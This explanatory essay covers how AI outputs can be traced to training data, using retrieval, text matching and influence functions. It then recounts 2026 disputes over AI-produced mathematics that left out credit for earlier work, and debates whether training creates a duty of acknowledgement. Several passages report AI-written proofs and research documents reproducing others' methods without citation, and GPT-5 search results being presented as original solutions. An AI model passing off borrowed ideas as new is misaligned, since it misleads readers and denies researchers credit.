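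Models retain facts more often than wording. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, wrote multiple-choice questions from documents in the training corpus of Olmo 2, including peS2o papers. The largest Olmo 2 model correctly answered 83 per cent of the questions from academic papers and 80 per cent of those from web pages, but only about 44 per cent of those about events after its release. That gap overstates the difference, because the researchers had dropped every question about later events that any Olmo 2 model got right in a preliminary test. For names that occur exactly once in the corpus, the models' internal activity often carried the relevant fact, with a score of 84 per cent on a test for it, but the models gave the right answer only 54 per cent of the time. The 214 °C may therefore be somewhere in the parameters even if the model gets the temperature wrong.

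A model can also know a fact without having read a sentence that states it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on English Wikipedia and found that it had learned about 660 of the facts they tested, such as which country a city is the capital of. They then removed the sentences that named both halves of each fact and trained the model again. The retrained model lost only 261 of those facts. Their filter may have missed some wordings of the facts, but the model could also have guessed many answers from related text.

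Methods are harder to trace, because a model that has learned a method applies it to material the source never mentioned. Yu and colleagues simulated this on a small scale by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on invented rules for sorting objects into queues, then asking it about new objects in new phrasing. To answer correctly, the model had to apply a rule rather than repeat a sentence. Similarly, if the chemists' article described a way of purifying catalysts, a model might suggest that method for a different compound without using any of the article's words.

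General skill, such as grammar, comes from far more text. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern and retrained their models. Without questions like "Which girls ran?", their largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 58.7 to 44.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing. But sentences without a pattern can also help to teach it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 patterns and removed the sentences that seemed to matter most among those without the pattern. This hurt the model's performance more than removing the same number of random sentences. The chemists' prose must have helped a little to teach grammar too, along with billions of other documents.

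### Retrieval: citing what the software looked up

When a chatbot answers with links, it has usually searched for documents, added them to the user's question and written an answer that cites them. This method, called *retrieval*, takes little computation beyond the search and processing the extra text. It works with any model because it doesn't require access to the training data.

The search works well for plain facts. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested BM25, an old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. They searched 365 million passages of web text for 5,415 facts. For 84.5 per cent of the facts, at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. BM25 does worse when a source makes the same point in different words.

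In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) reports that models often cite the wrong source. The cited document may not support the claim, or the model may have relied on a different document. Silvello also mentions an experiment in which people trusted answers with citations too much, even when the citations were random.

Even a perfect retrieval citation doesn't show what training contributed. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that documents can shape an answer through the model's parameters or through the text in its context, and retrieval covers only the context. Suppose a user asks for the best temperature for KX-4. The model may have learned the figure from the chemists' article, but its search finds a 2024 review that repeats the figure, and it cites the review. The citation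 is useful because the reader can check the claim, but the chemists get no credit. A model can also cite a paper published after its training ended.

### Text matching: finding the same words

Ai2's *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes an answer from an Olmo model and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches an index of 4.6 trillion tokens, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. This order lets the software find a phrase in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list. OLMoTrace keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each.

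The index fills 40 terabytes of fast disks, but the average search takes 4.46 seconds and needs no specialised AI chips. Barmina and colleagues used between 60,000 and 70,000 processor hours to build such an index for the Olmo 3 corpus.

The method almost always traces exact text to its source. Barmina and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on 360 passages from training documents. It found the wording every time and the original document 357 times. The other three passages each appeared in more than ten documents, so the software showed some of those instead of the original.

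A training document that shares wording with a model's answer may not be a relevant source. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the documents OLMoTrace found for 98 answers on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. In one of their examples, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of an answer or as citations for it.

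The method's greatest weakness is rewording. A match for "KX-4 works best at 214 °C" disappears if the model writes that the catalyst "performs best a little above 210 degrees". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* (2026) tested this on computer code, in which programmers can rename variables without changing what a program does. In its tests, OLMoTrace beat a rival method on renamed passages of 7 tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points lower than the rival's, because each renamed variable broke the match.

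### Influence: estimating what moved the model

Influence methods ask how an output would have changed if the model had trained on slightly different data. Since they compare effects on the parameters and not wording, they could in principle recognise an idea that someone has restated. The usual formula, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, is

−∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

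Here z is a training document and z′ is the output in question. L(z) and L(z′) are the model's losses on them, so a low L(z′) means that the model assigns the output a high probability. ∇ is the gradient, a list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. The raised T means multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the results. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole corpus, which describes how the slopes change as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

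The formula follows because training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, where the average slope is zero. Giving document z a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to that slope. The parameters then move until they cancel this addition. Moving them changes the slope by H times the movement, so the movement must be −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying the movement by the slope of the output's loss gives the change in that loss, and dividing by ε gives the formula.

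For example, take a model with a single parameter. Suppose H is 4, the slope for the document is −2 and the slope for the output is −1. The influence is −(−1) × ¼ × (−2), or −0.5. The minus sign means that more weight on the document would have lowered the output's loss and made it more probable. If H were 40, the influence would be ten times smaller, because the rest of the corpus would hold the parameter more firmly in place. (Some researchers leave out the minus sign at the front, because they ask what happens when one removes the document.)

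Real models break the assumptions because developers rarely train a large model until its average loss is as low as it can go, and its H may have no usable inverse. Training the same model twice also gives somewhat different results, and this variation can obscure the effect of a single document. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies have found influence scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers actually change the data.

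The method also takes a lot of computation and storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries, so everyone uses approximations. Chang and colleagues shrank the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers, but their index of a 160-billion-token corpus still took up 87 terabytes. At that rate, the Olmo 3 corpus would need more than 3,000 terabytes. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) cut the storage by a factor of up to 20 and applied their method to a model with 70 billion parameters, but traced only 3.8 million training examples.

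In the test with 5,415 facts, Chang and colleagues' influence method ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 51.5 per cent of them, compared with 84.5 per cent for BM25. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because influence methods are designed to find passages that affected the model, whether or not they state the fact. When the researchers trained the model for one more step on the passages each method had retrieved, the influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's did.

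The passages that influenced the model's answers were often not ones a scholar would cite. The model answered correctly that the Ethiopian runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage with the most influence on that answer was about a political scientist in California with the same first name, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.

Sindlinger and colleagues had a firmer standard, because they knew which facts and grammatical patterns a model could no longer handle once certain sentences were removed. They checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed. For their largest model and the best method in each case, the share ranged from 30 to 86 per cent for grammar. For facts it was at most 35 per cent, and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. Two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia facts mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris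 but not France. The researchers warn that using such scores to share out payments could mean paying the wrong people.

Tracing is even harder when a fact is repeated, although influence methods should be good at recognising restatements. Yu and colleagues trained their model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact had one, but fewer than 10 per cent when each had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. On the invented sorting rules, none of the gradient-based methods found more than 32 per cent.

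The poor results came partly from averaging over the whole document, which diluted evidence that lay in only a few words. They also came from the factor 1 − *p*, which nearly eliminates the contribution of words that a model has learned to predict confidently. Yu and colleagues removed that factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points. BM25 did well throughout, but only because the invented facts contained distinctive names that a word search could find. It would have had fewer words to match if a later paper had used another name for KX-4.

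Even with better approximations, measuring each paper's influence separately can miss what papers contribute together. If a model learns the same method from 50 papers, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero. Removing all 50, however, might leave the model without the method. The same difficulty arises in crediting the hundreds of papers a reviewer has learned from.

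### Models with closed corpora

Outsiders can try text matching or influence methods only if the developer has released the training corpus, and influence methods also require the model's parameters. Wührl and colleagues note that companies that sell access to their models do not even disclose what they trained on. Silvello concludes that tracing outputs to training data is realistic only for open models with documented corpora.

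Users of a closed model can see only what it writes. If it reproduces pages of a novel, the novel was almost certainly in the training data. If it can't reproduce the KX-4 article, the article may still have been in the data, since even the open models rarely continued documents known to be in their corpora. Neither result would show which papers contributed to a particular answer.

A developer with an index like Ai2's can check in seconds whether a given paper is in its training corpus. It could do the same for a customer's drafts, unless someone had reworded them before training. OpenAI could therefore find out whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts were in its training data far more easily than whether the drafts had helped with the proof.

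## Missing sources in results produced by AI

Outsiders can rarely show that a particular paper helped a closed model produce a proof, but they can often show that part of the proof was already published and ask why nobody cited it. Mathematicians did this several times in 2026, most publicly after OpenAI released ten results on 1 August.

Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, produced the arguments. OpenAI estimated that finding them cost roughly $2,000. Its staff then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model verified the proofs in Lean. The release included OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a set of notes in which an AI model used the original chains of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning) to reconstruct how each proof developed. The announcement at first described the ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least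 a decade".

### A step in the sphere-packing proof

One of the ten results gives an upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with many dimensions. It builds on a method that Dmitry Gorbachev and, independently, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies developed in the early 2000s. The method uses a function *f* that is zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform *f̂* (which describes *f* as a mixture of waves) is never negative. If balls of diameter 1 are centred on a regular lattice that includes the origin, the values of *f* at all the centres add up to at most *f*(0), because every other centre is at least 1 away from the origin. A standard identity, Poisson summation, shows that the same total is at least *f̂*(0)/*V*, where *V* is the volume of space per ball. So there are at most *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) balls per unit of volume. The argument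 extends to irregular packings.

In one dimension the balls are rods of length 1. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 − |*x*| when *x* lies between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. Then *f*(0) is 1, and *f̂*(0), which equals the area under *f*, is also 1. This gives the obvious limit of one rod per unit of length. In high dimensions nobody knew how good the best *f* could be. Astra proved that the best limit is multiplied by about 0.658 with each added dimension, compared with about 0.660 for the 1978 record.

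The model had to control *f* and *f̂* together. It used the *Mellin transform*, an integral that turns a function of distance into one of a new variable *t*. If *g* depends only on distance, the Mellin transform of *ĝ* at *t* is that of *g* at −*t* times a known factor, which is simpler to work with than the integral that defines *ĝ*.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised this step. In a note dated 3 August, *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026), he objected that OpenAI presented the transform as the first new idea of the proof. He and Cohn had already applied it to the same kind of function in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24* (Miller, 2016), where they found unexplained patterns of rational numbers in its values. When Miller searched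 Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", that paper was the first result, but an hour later OpenAI's own posting ranked above it.

Scientific American reported that the proof hinges on Miller's argument. Miller makes a weaker claim in his own note, comparing OpenAI to an academic who announces a stunning result while "plagiarizing less-critical details". The AI-written notes also place the decisive step later, in an estimate that the 2016 abstract does not mention. But Miller told the magazine that the omissions looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

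The critics disagree about whether OpenAI cited the 2016 paper at all. Miller wrote that it did not. According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post from September, the manuscript cites it once, for a preliminary step, which would not credit it for any other step. Both may be right, because Miller was reading the notes, which are separate from the manuscript. OpenAI may also have added the reference after Miller complained. It told Scientific American that it would make small updates that week, and the reference list in Thom (2026), *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, dates the updated manuscript to 6 August.

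Miller thinks the model must have trained on his paper, and asks what else could explain the similarity. Training is a likely explanation, but a capable model could also have applied the Mellin transform here without having seen his paper. The transform is more than a century old, and analysts often use it on functions of distance.

### The non-sofic group

A *group* is a set of operations in which any two combine to make a third and each can be undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For example, the integers under addition are sofic. On a clock with a million hours, moving forward 3 hours and then 4 has the same effect as moving 7, and small sums never go all the way around the clock. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew of a group that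 wasn't sofic until Astra found one more than 25 years later.

The proof relies on two earlier results. In 2016 Gábor Kun showed that finite approximations to groups with a kind of rigidity called property (T) split into well-connected pieces after small changes. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom showed that an approximation made of a single such piece severely restricts any other group that commutes with the approximated group. Astra matched the pieces and extracted one to which the 2019 result applies, then chose a group that violates the restriction. According to the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Kun works, the manuscript names both results as the main inputs to this part of the proof.

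The announcement was less accurate than the manuscript. Kun's paper came out in June 2016, just over ten years earlier, but the one with Thom was only seven years old. OpenAI could say that neither made progress on "the main result", which is literally true because neither produced a non-sofic group. But most readers would take the announcement's wording to mean that nobody had got any closer.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, had gone through an early version of the manuscript with two colleagues on 31 July. In *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026), he builds other examples from Astra's criterion, which he considers the main novelty. He thinks experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the criterion but might never have thought to state it. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and blamed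 a "big PR machine" for the claim about the decade.

OpenAI withdrew that claim on 3 August. The announcement now describes each result as resolving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. As flyingpenguin points out, the page still has its original date and no note of the change, so readers cannot tell that it was edited. Kun and Thom posted a paper on 7 August that builds on Astra's criterion and cites it.

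Fournier-Facio's own note also lacked some references at first. Two colleagues pointed out missing citations, and a third told him who had first noticed a connection that Astra's proof uses. He remarks that such corrections are possible only when a paper has a named author with an email address. OpenAI's manuscript had neither. Miller could not find a contact address, tried other ways to get in touch, and had still received no answer on 16 August.

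### Yang–Mills: checking before release

In October OpenAI gave outsiders a larger part in its releases. Its models had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, the company called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand them. The shepherds for Yang–Mills were five theorists, including the Nobel laureate David Gross, who chaired the group, and Arthur Jaffe, who had helped to write the official statement of the problem.

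The committee kept the proof private while it worked. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. Two days later, Lausson reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) that mathematicians were pressing for the proof's release and that the committee planned to publish the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later. The Lean version came out on 10 November with a part still missing, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). On 25 November the committee released everything else it held.

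In their statement that day, Douglas and colleagues described two shortcomings. The first was that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was initially slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The second was that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The statement does not name that work or the people who did it.

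The committee saw both shortcomings as reasons for a short, fixed delay before release, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. It noted that arXiv already holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. But the members accepted that a group should not set the policy it applies, and said that physicists should decide the matter openly, preferably through a professional society. Until then, they would release material as it arrived and mark it as unassessed.

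Keeping a proof secret makes missing credit harder to find, because the people most likely to notice a borrowed idea are those who had it, and they cannot check a proof they have not seen. Miller published his complaint two days after the August release. The Yang–Mills committee needed a month, although it also had harder questions to answer, and the uncredited researchers could not object during that time.

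Releasing everything at once, by contrast, leaves readers to find the sources, and most will have time for only a few files. On 6 October OpenAI posted more than 700 unexamined mathematical files. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics called this a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. A fixed delay might work better if the committee used it to send the relevant passages to the authors whose work they seem to rest on.

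### Examples, and answers already in print

A proof shows its steps, but an example may reveal nothing about how it was found. In October 2026 the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo discussed examples of elliptic curves that Claude had produced. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x* + 1, and number theorists study its solutions in fractions. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted him on Mastodon as saying it was unfortunate that somebody else had to reverse engineer the examples to learn that Claude had exploited the work of Elkies, and of Elkies with Zev Klagsbrun. In 2024 Elkies and Klagsbrun announced a curve with at least 29 independent solutions, a record at the time.

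One remark cannot show how much Claude took from them. The omission was easy to miss because anyone can check that a curve has the claimed solutions without knowing which method produced it.

A year earlier, OpenAI had claimed credit for results that were entirely other people's. Kevin Weil, then a vice president of the company, wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact it had found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, and Weil deleted his post. GPT-5's search was useful because it found papers Bloom had missed, but presenting the solutions as its own discoveries denied credit to the people who wrote those papers.

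OpenAI handled another Erdős problem much better in May 2026. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that *n* points in a plane cannot have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a square grid does. A model disproved this by finding arrangements with many more such pairs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the result as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have accepted from humans. Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, worked through the argument and rewrote it. They traced one of its starting points to an idea of Philippe Michel, Kannan Soundararajan, Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Experts who understand a proof well enough to explain it are also likely to see where its ideas came from.

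### How often AI-written research copies

Cases that reach the news do not show how common the problem is. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi tried to measure it in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025). They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work that each one resembled, whereas evaluators usually rate how novel such documents seem.

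The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent, either matched the method of an earlier paper step by step or borrowed a significant part of it, without acknowledging the source. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the earlier papers. Most of the other 38 documents also resembled existing work to some degree, and only a few looked completely new. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly at catching the copied ideas.

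Because the study covered only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. The models were also much weaker than Astra, so the figure may not hold for current ones. An equally thorough search would also find unacknowledged borrowing in some human proposals. The study does show that a document can reproduce somebody's method in new words and look original to a reader who is not searching for the source.

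### Who should have given the credit

The pattern in these cases has a partly technical explanation. A proof that uses a theorem without proving it has a gap unless it names the theorem, so the author has to cite it. Astra's proof used the results of Kun and Thom this way, and the manuscript cites them. But an author can carry out a technique on the page, so the argument is complete without a reference. The Mellin transform in the sphere-packing proof is a technique, as are the ways of finding elliptic curves and most of the methods in Gupta and Pruthi's documents.

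Bad writing makes the problem worse. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen examines another of the August results, on games that two players with shared quantum states play many times in parallel. He complains that the manuscript explains standard material at length and then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper without comment. This makes it harder for readers to tell which steps are new, and therefore which ones need a source.

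Whether a borrowed idea needs a citation depends on how specific it is and whether the field still credits it to someone, not on how easy the source was to find.

| Result | Earlier work | Specific and still credited? | Could the publisher have found it? | Who owed the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Cohn and Miller, 2016 | The transform is a common tool, but its use on these functions is specific | Yes, as the first result of a web search | The staff who prepared the manuscript and notes |
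| Non-sofic group | Kun, 2016; Kun and Thom, 2019 | Yes | Yes, and the manuscript cites both | Whoever approved the announcement |
| Yang–Mills | Work that the committee's statement leaves unnamed | Yes, in the committee's judgement | Probably, since the committee did | The staff who submitted the proof |
| Elliptic curves | Elkies; Elkies and Klagsbrun | Yes, if the reverse engineering is right | Probably, by examining how Claude found the curves | Whoever published the examples |
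| Ten Erdős problems | Published solutions | Yes | Yes, because the model had just found them | Weil |

The sphere-packing entry is the most debatable. Miller and Cohn devoted part of a section of their paper to the transform, for the same functions Astra was studying, so a referee who knew the paper would have asked for a reference. If the paper had mentioned the transform only in passing, a reference would have been a courtesy. The omission does not establish misconduct under the American federal standard, because it may have come from a careless, hurried literature search. Carelessness became a weaker excuse once Miller published his complaint.

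In its August announcement, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which does not cover whether they credit the right people. After the complaints, a spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Those standards include looking for earlier work before claiming that an idea is new. The search would have taken little work compared with the staff time spent on the manuscripts, and ten months earlier GPT-5 had found papers that specialists had missed.

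None of these obligations to cite depends on what the model trained on. If Astra had never processed Miller's paper, OpenAI would still have owed him a reference once it learned of the paper, as Ramanujan owed Rogers one. The ordinary rule about published results therefore covers these cases without training-data attribution. It gives no credit to authors whose papers made the model better at mathematics but whose ideas aren't recognisable in any of its proofs.

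## Does training on papers create a duty to acknowledge them?

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing about whether AI companies owe anything to authors whose papers they train on if nobody recognises those authors' ideas in the results.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, makes the fullest case for extending citation norms to AI. It grew out of a workshop in Leiden, in the Netherlands, in September 2025. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, recalls that 60 people from ten countries attended, including philosophers and social scientists. He and 15 others then spent eight months drafting the text and consulting colleagues.

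The drafters list five values they consider characteristic of mathematics, one of which is that results have specific authors, who take credit for discovering them and responsibility for their correctness. They argue that AI systems drawing on the "published mathematical commons" undermine this arrangement, because models trained on published work often produce text that doesn't properly cite the people whose work it combines. They add that developers obtained much of their training data by exploiting licences written without AI in mind, or by breaching copyright.

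They therefore recommend that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, attribute earlier research properly and keep credit and responsibility with human beings. They also recommend that mathematical societies defend authors' rights, so that nobody uses their work as training data without consent, and that companies follow the declaration's principles. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden who worked on the text, considers the recommendation to companies the most important. He says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that companies are using the work of mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI development.

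More than 130 people had signed the Leiden Declaration by the time it came out, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, and by late July it had over 3,000 signatures. The Fields medallists Peter Scholze and Terence Tao endorsed it, as did the International Mathematical Union, although the union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The executive committee of the European Mathematical Society (EMS) decided against a formal endorsement. In EMS's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), the committee called the text valuable but said that its own discussions had been divided and that AI's opportunities deserved more attention. Timothy Gowers, who attended the workshop, did not sign either.

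The drafters treat missing attribution mainly as a fault in what models produce. Their main complaint about training itself is that developers did it without consent. Consent and credit are separate, since an author could agree to training and still want credit, or receive credit and still object. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) compare the "murky provenance" of training data with that of medical data from experiments on prisoners in the Second World War, though they grant that the case of training data is far less gruesome. Citing the source of such data doesn't settle whether anyone should use it.

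The drafters therefore never quite argue that training creates a debt of acknowledgement by itself. Someone who thinks it does needs four premises:

1. Anyone who contributes to science must acknowledge the published work they relied on.
2. Training a model on papers is relying on them in that sense.
3. The norm binds the company or laboratory that trains the model.
4. Some acknowledgement that the developer could feasibly give would do what citations do.

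If all four premises are true, the developer owes the papers' authors an acknowledgement. The last is necessary because nobody has a duty to do something impossible or pointless.

### Debts for a general education

The first premise is too broad, because scientists owe references for specific ideas, not for their general education. A typical paper mostly gives a model a little practice at predicting scientific prose and recalling facts that many other papers repeat. If that counts as general education, it creates no duty to acknowledge the paper.

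Even for specific ideas, the norm lets most credit lapse. The mathematician David Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that someone whose proof relies on a theorem cites that theorem, but not the earlier results used to prove it. He expects AI to speed up this loss of credit, however well companies behave. If one AI-written paper cites a human's theorem and the next cites only the first paper, the human gets no credit in the second.

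A defender of the duty can reply that the reasons for excusing students don't all apply to developers. Citing a teacher would usually credit someone who didn't make the discovery, but the discoverers themselves wrote many of the papers in a training corpus. Students also give back to the scientific community later, by writing, refereeing and teaching, and over a career they cite many of the people they learned from. A company that sells access to a model gives back in other ways, if at all.

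These differences are real, but what a model gains from general reading still isn't tied to any particular statement, so there is nowhere to put a reference. Because the field gets nothing in return, the company has a reason to give something back to it, which is different from citing researchers individually.

### Is training learning or use?

Gowers thinks that training resembles learning. Almost all new mathematics is posted on arXiv, so it is on the open internet. Mathematicians don't object when other people use their articles to become better mathematicians, and are usually delighted. Someone who objects to a machine doing the same, he argues, must have a reason for not wanting machines to improve at mathematics. He can imagine such reasons, including the threat to the profession and the danger that mathematical ability will carry over to more harmful kinds of reasoning. Gowers was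 writing about consent, but the comparison also bears on credit. It suggests that if a student owes no references for becoming a better mathematician by reading papers, a developer owes none for training a model on them.

However, this comparison treats the model as the student, and the norms apply to people. The developer has not read the papers or learned mathematics from them, but has used them as material for a product.

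Suppose a student read as many papers as there are PDFs in Olmo 3's corpus, 83.8 million, which would take her about 23,000 years at ten a day. Her reading differs from an ordinary student's only in amount, and if she owed nothing for reading the hundredth paper, it is hard to see why she would for the millionth. When she writes a paper, she must cite the specific ideas she uses, and she can do so because she remembers where she read them. The developer is more like the school that chose her reading, which doesn't cite its library but normally tells people what is on the reading list.

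Suppose a scholar remembers everything she reads except who wrote it. She can describe the fictional chemists' way of purifying catalysts in detail, but she sincerely believes it is common knowledge or her own idea. She knows she always forgets sources, so publishing without searching for them would be reckless rather than an honest mistake. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, describes a familiar version of this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Someone forgets a conversation and later "independently" rediscovers an idea from it. Juhász compares this to a model that had the conversation in its training data.

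Real models retain less than this scholar, but they lose their sources as she does, and their developers know it. Some developers make the loss worse. Preparing peS2o involved deleting each paper's reference list, which is like cutting the notes out of the scholar's books before she reads them. Even so, she wrongs nobody by reading, and people would have a complaint against her only when she published or taught somebody else's idea as her own.

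A third developer takes a model with ordinary language skills, trains it further on the chemists' article alone and sells it as an adviser on catalysts. Nearly everyone would say that this developer should name the article, since everything special about the product comes from it. If the developer adds a second article, it should name both. Each further article makes the others matter less, but there is no particular point at which the developer stops relying on them. After ten million articles, the chemists' paper may still be the only source for an answer about their catalyst, KX-4. But leaving out any single paper would usually make no noticeable difference to the model.

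Olmo 3 therefore relies on the papers as a group, which make up about a seventh of its training text, but negligibly on most individual papers. In their declaration, which Tao posted, the Fields medallists describe AI systems as "building on a vast body of previous human work", which fairly describes a collective debt. It doesn't follow that the developer must acknowledge the authors individually.

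Reactions to earlier models also suggest that training by itself is not what bothers people most. Google trained BERT, a language model that was not built to write text, partly on copyrighted novels collected without their authors' consent. Wührl and colleagues note that this caused some concern, but that current models have drawn many more objections because they produce texts people can read in place of the originals. This is weak evidence, since few novelists may have heard of BERT.

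A developer who trains a model on papers is more like a scientist using data than like a reader. A researcher who trains a program to find tumours in a hospital's scans identifies the scans and cites the data set. Silvello describes principles from a group called FORCE11, under which data sets deserve citations that give credit and let readers trace and verify the data. He admits that adoption is far from universal. Under these principles, a developer should name its corpora, but the citation would credit whoever compiled the corpus, not the people who wrote the papers in it.

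### A company that keeps its methods secret

Companies often use published science without citing it. A coffee company that improves its roasting after reading a chemist's article doesn't cite the article on the packet, and the chemist doesn't expect it to. A firm that trains a model and only sells access to it could claim to be in the same position, since it takes no part in Merton's exchange of findings for recognition.

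AI companies withhold a lot of information about their work. Jim Portegies, the mathematician who led the work on the Leiden Declaration, gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The company announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

A company that announces results as science and wants mathematicians to recognise them is asking for credit, so it can hardly refuse the same norm's duty to credit the earlier work behind those results. OpenAI seems to accept this. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied its October release of more than 700 files, describes protocols for revising the papers and handling citations, and includes a commitment to improve the citations in future releases.

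OpenAI had taken advice on that release from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine researchers who accept no payment for the work. According to AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of its members about setting up an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The group has no power over any company's decisions.

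AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared a week before the files. It draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and addresses its recommendations to any AI laboratory whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. One norm it describes is that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. By Hart's test, the norms now apply to the companies, because mathematicians expect them to comply and criticise them when they don't. Even so, the October files came from a model that outsiders cannot use, although AGMAI had asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on such models.

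Being answerable for a theorem doesn't make a company answerable for everything in its training data. A broader argument appeals to fairness. In 1955 Hart argued that when people restrict their own freedom to keep a shared enterprise going, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Mathematicians publish openly and credit one another, and companies have benefited from the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that nobody acquires duties by receiving benefits they never asked for, such as entertainment from the neighbours' loudspeakers. His objection doesn't apply to a company that used software to collect millions of papers. But fairness would require the company only to follow the same rules as scientists, and scientists don't cite their general education.

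### What a list of millions of papers could do

A developer who accepted the duty could try to fulfil it by listing everything. At 40 entries a page, a printed list of Olmo 3's PDFs would run to about two million pages, so a searchable file is more practical.

A list of every paper used to train a model would not support any claim, because it would not connect any statement to a particular paper. It would also give credit poorly. If citation indexes counted the list, a chemist with 20 papers on it would gain 20 citations from each new model, whether the papers were brilliant or useless, so the list would reward quantity. Scientific credit is useful because it is uneven, and a hiring committee learns something from a citation only if the citing author could have left it out.

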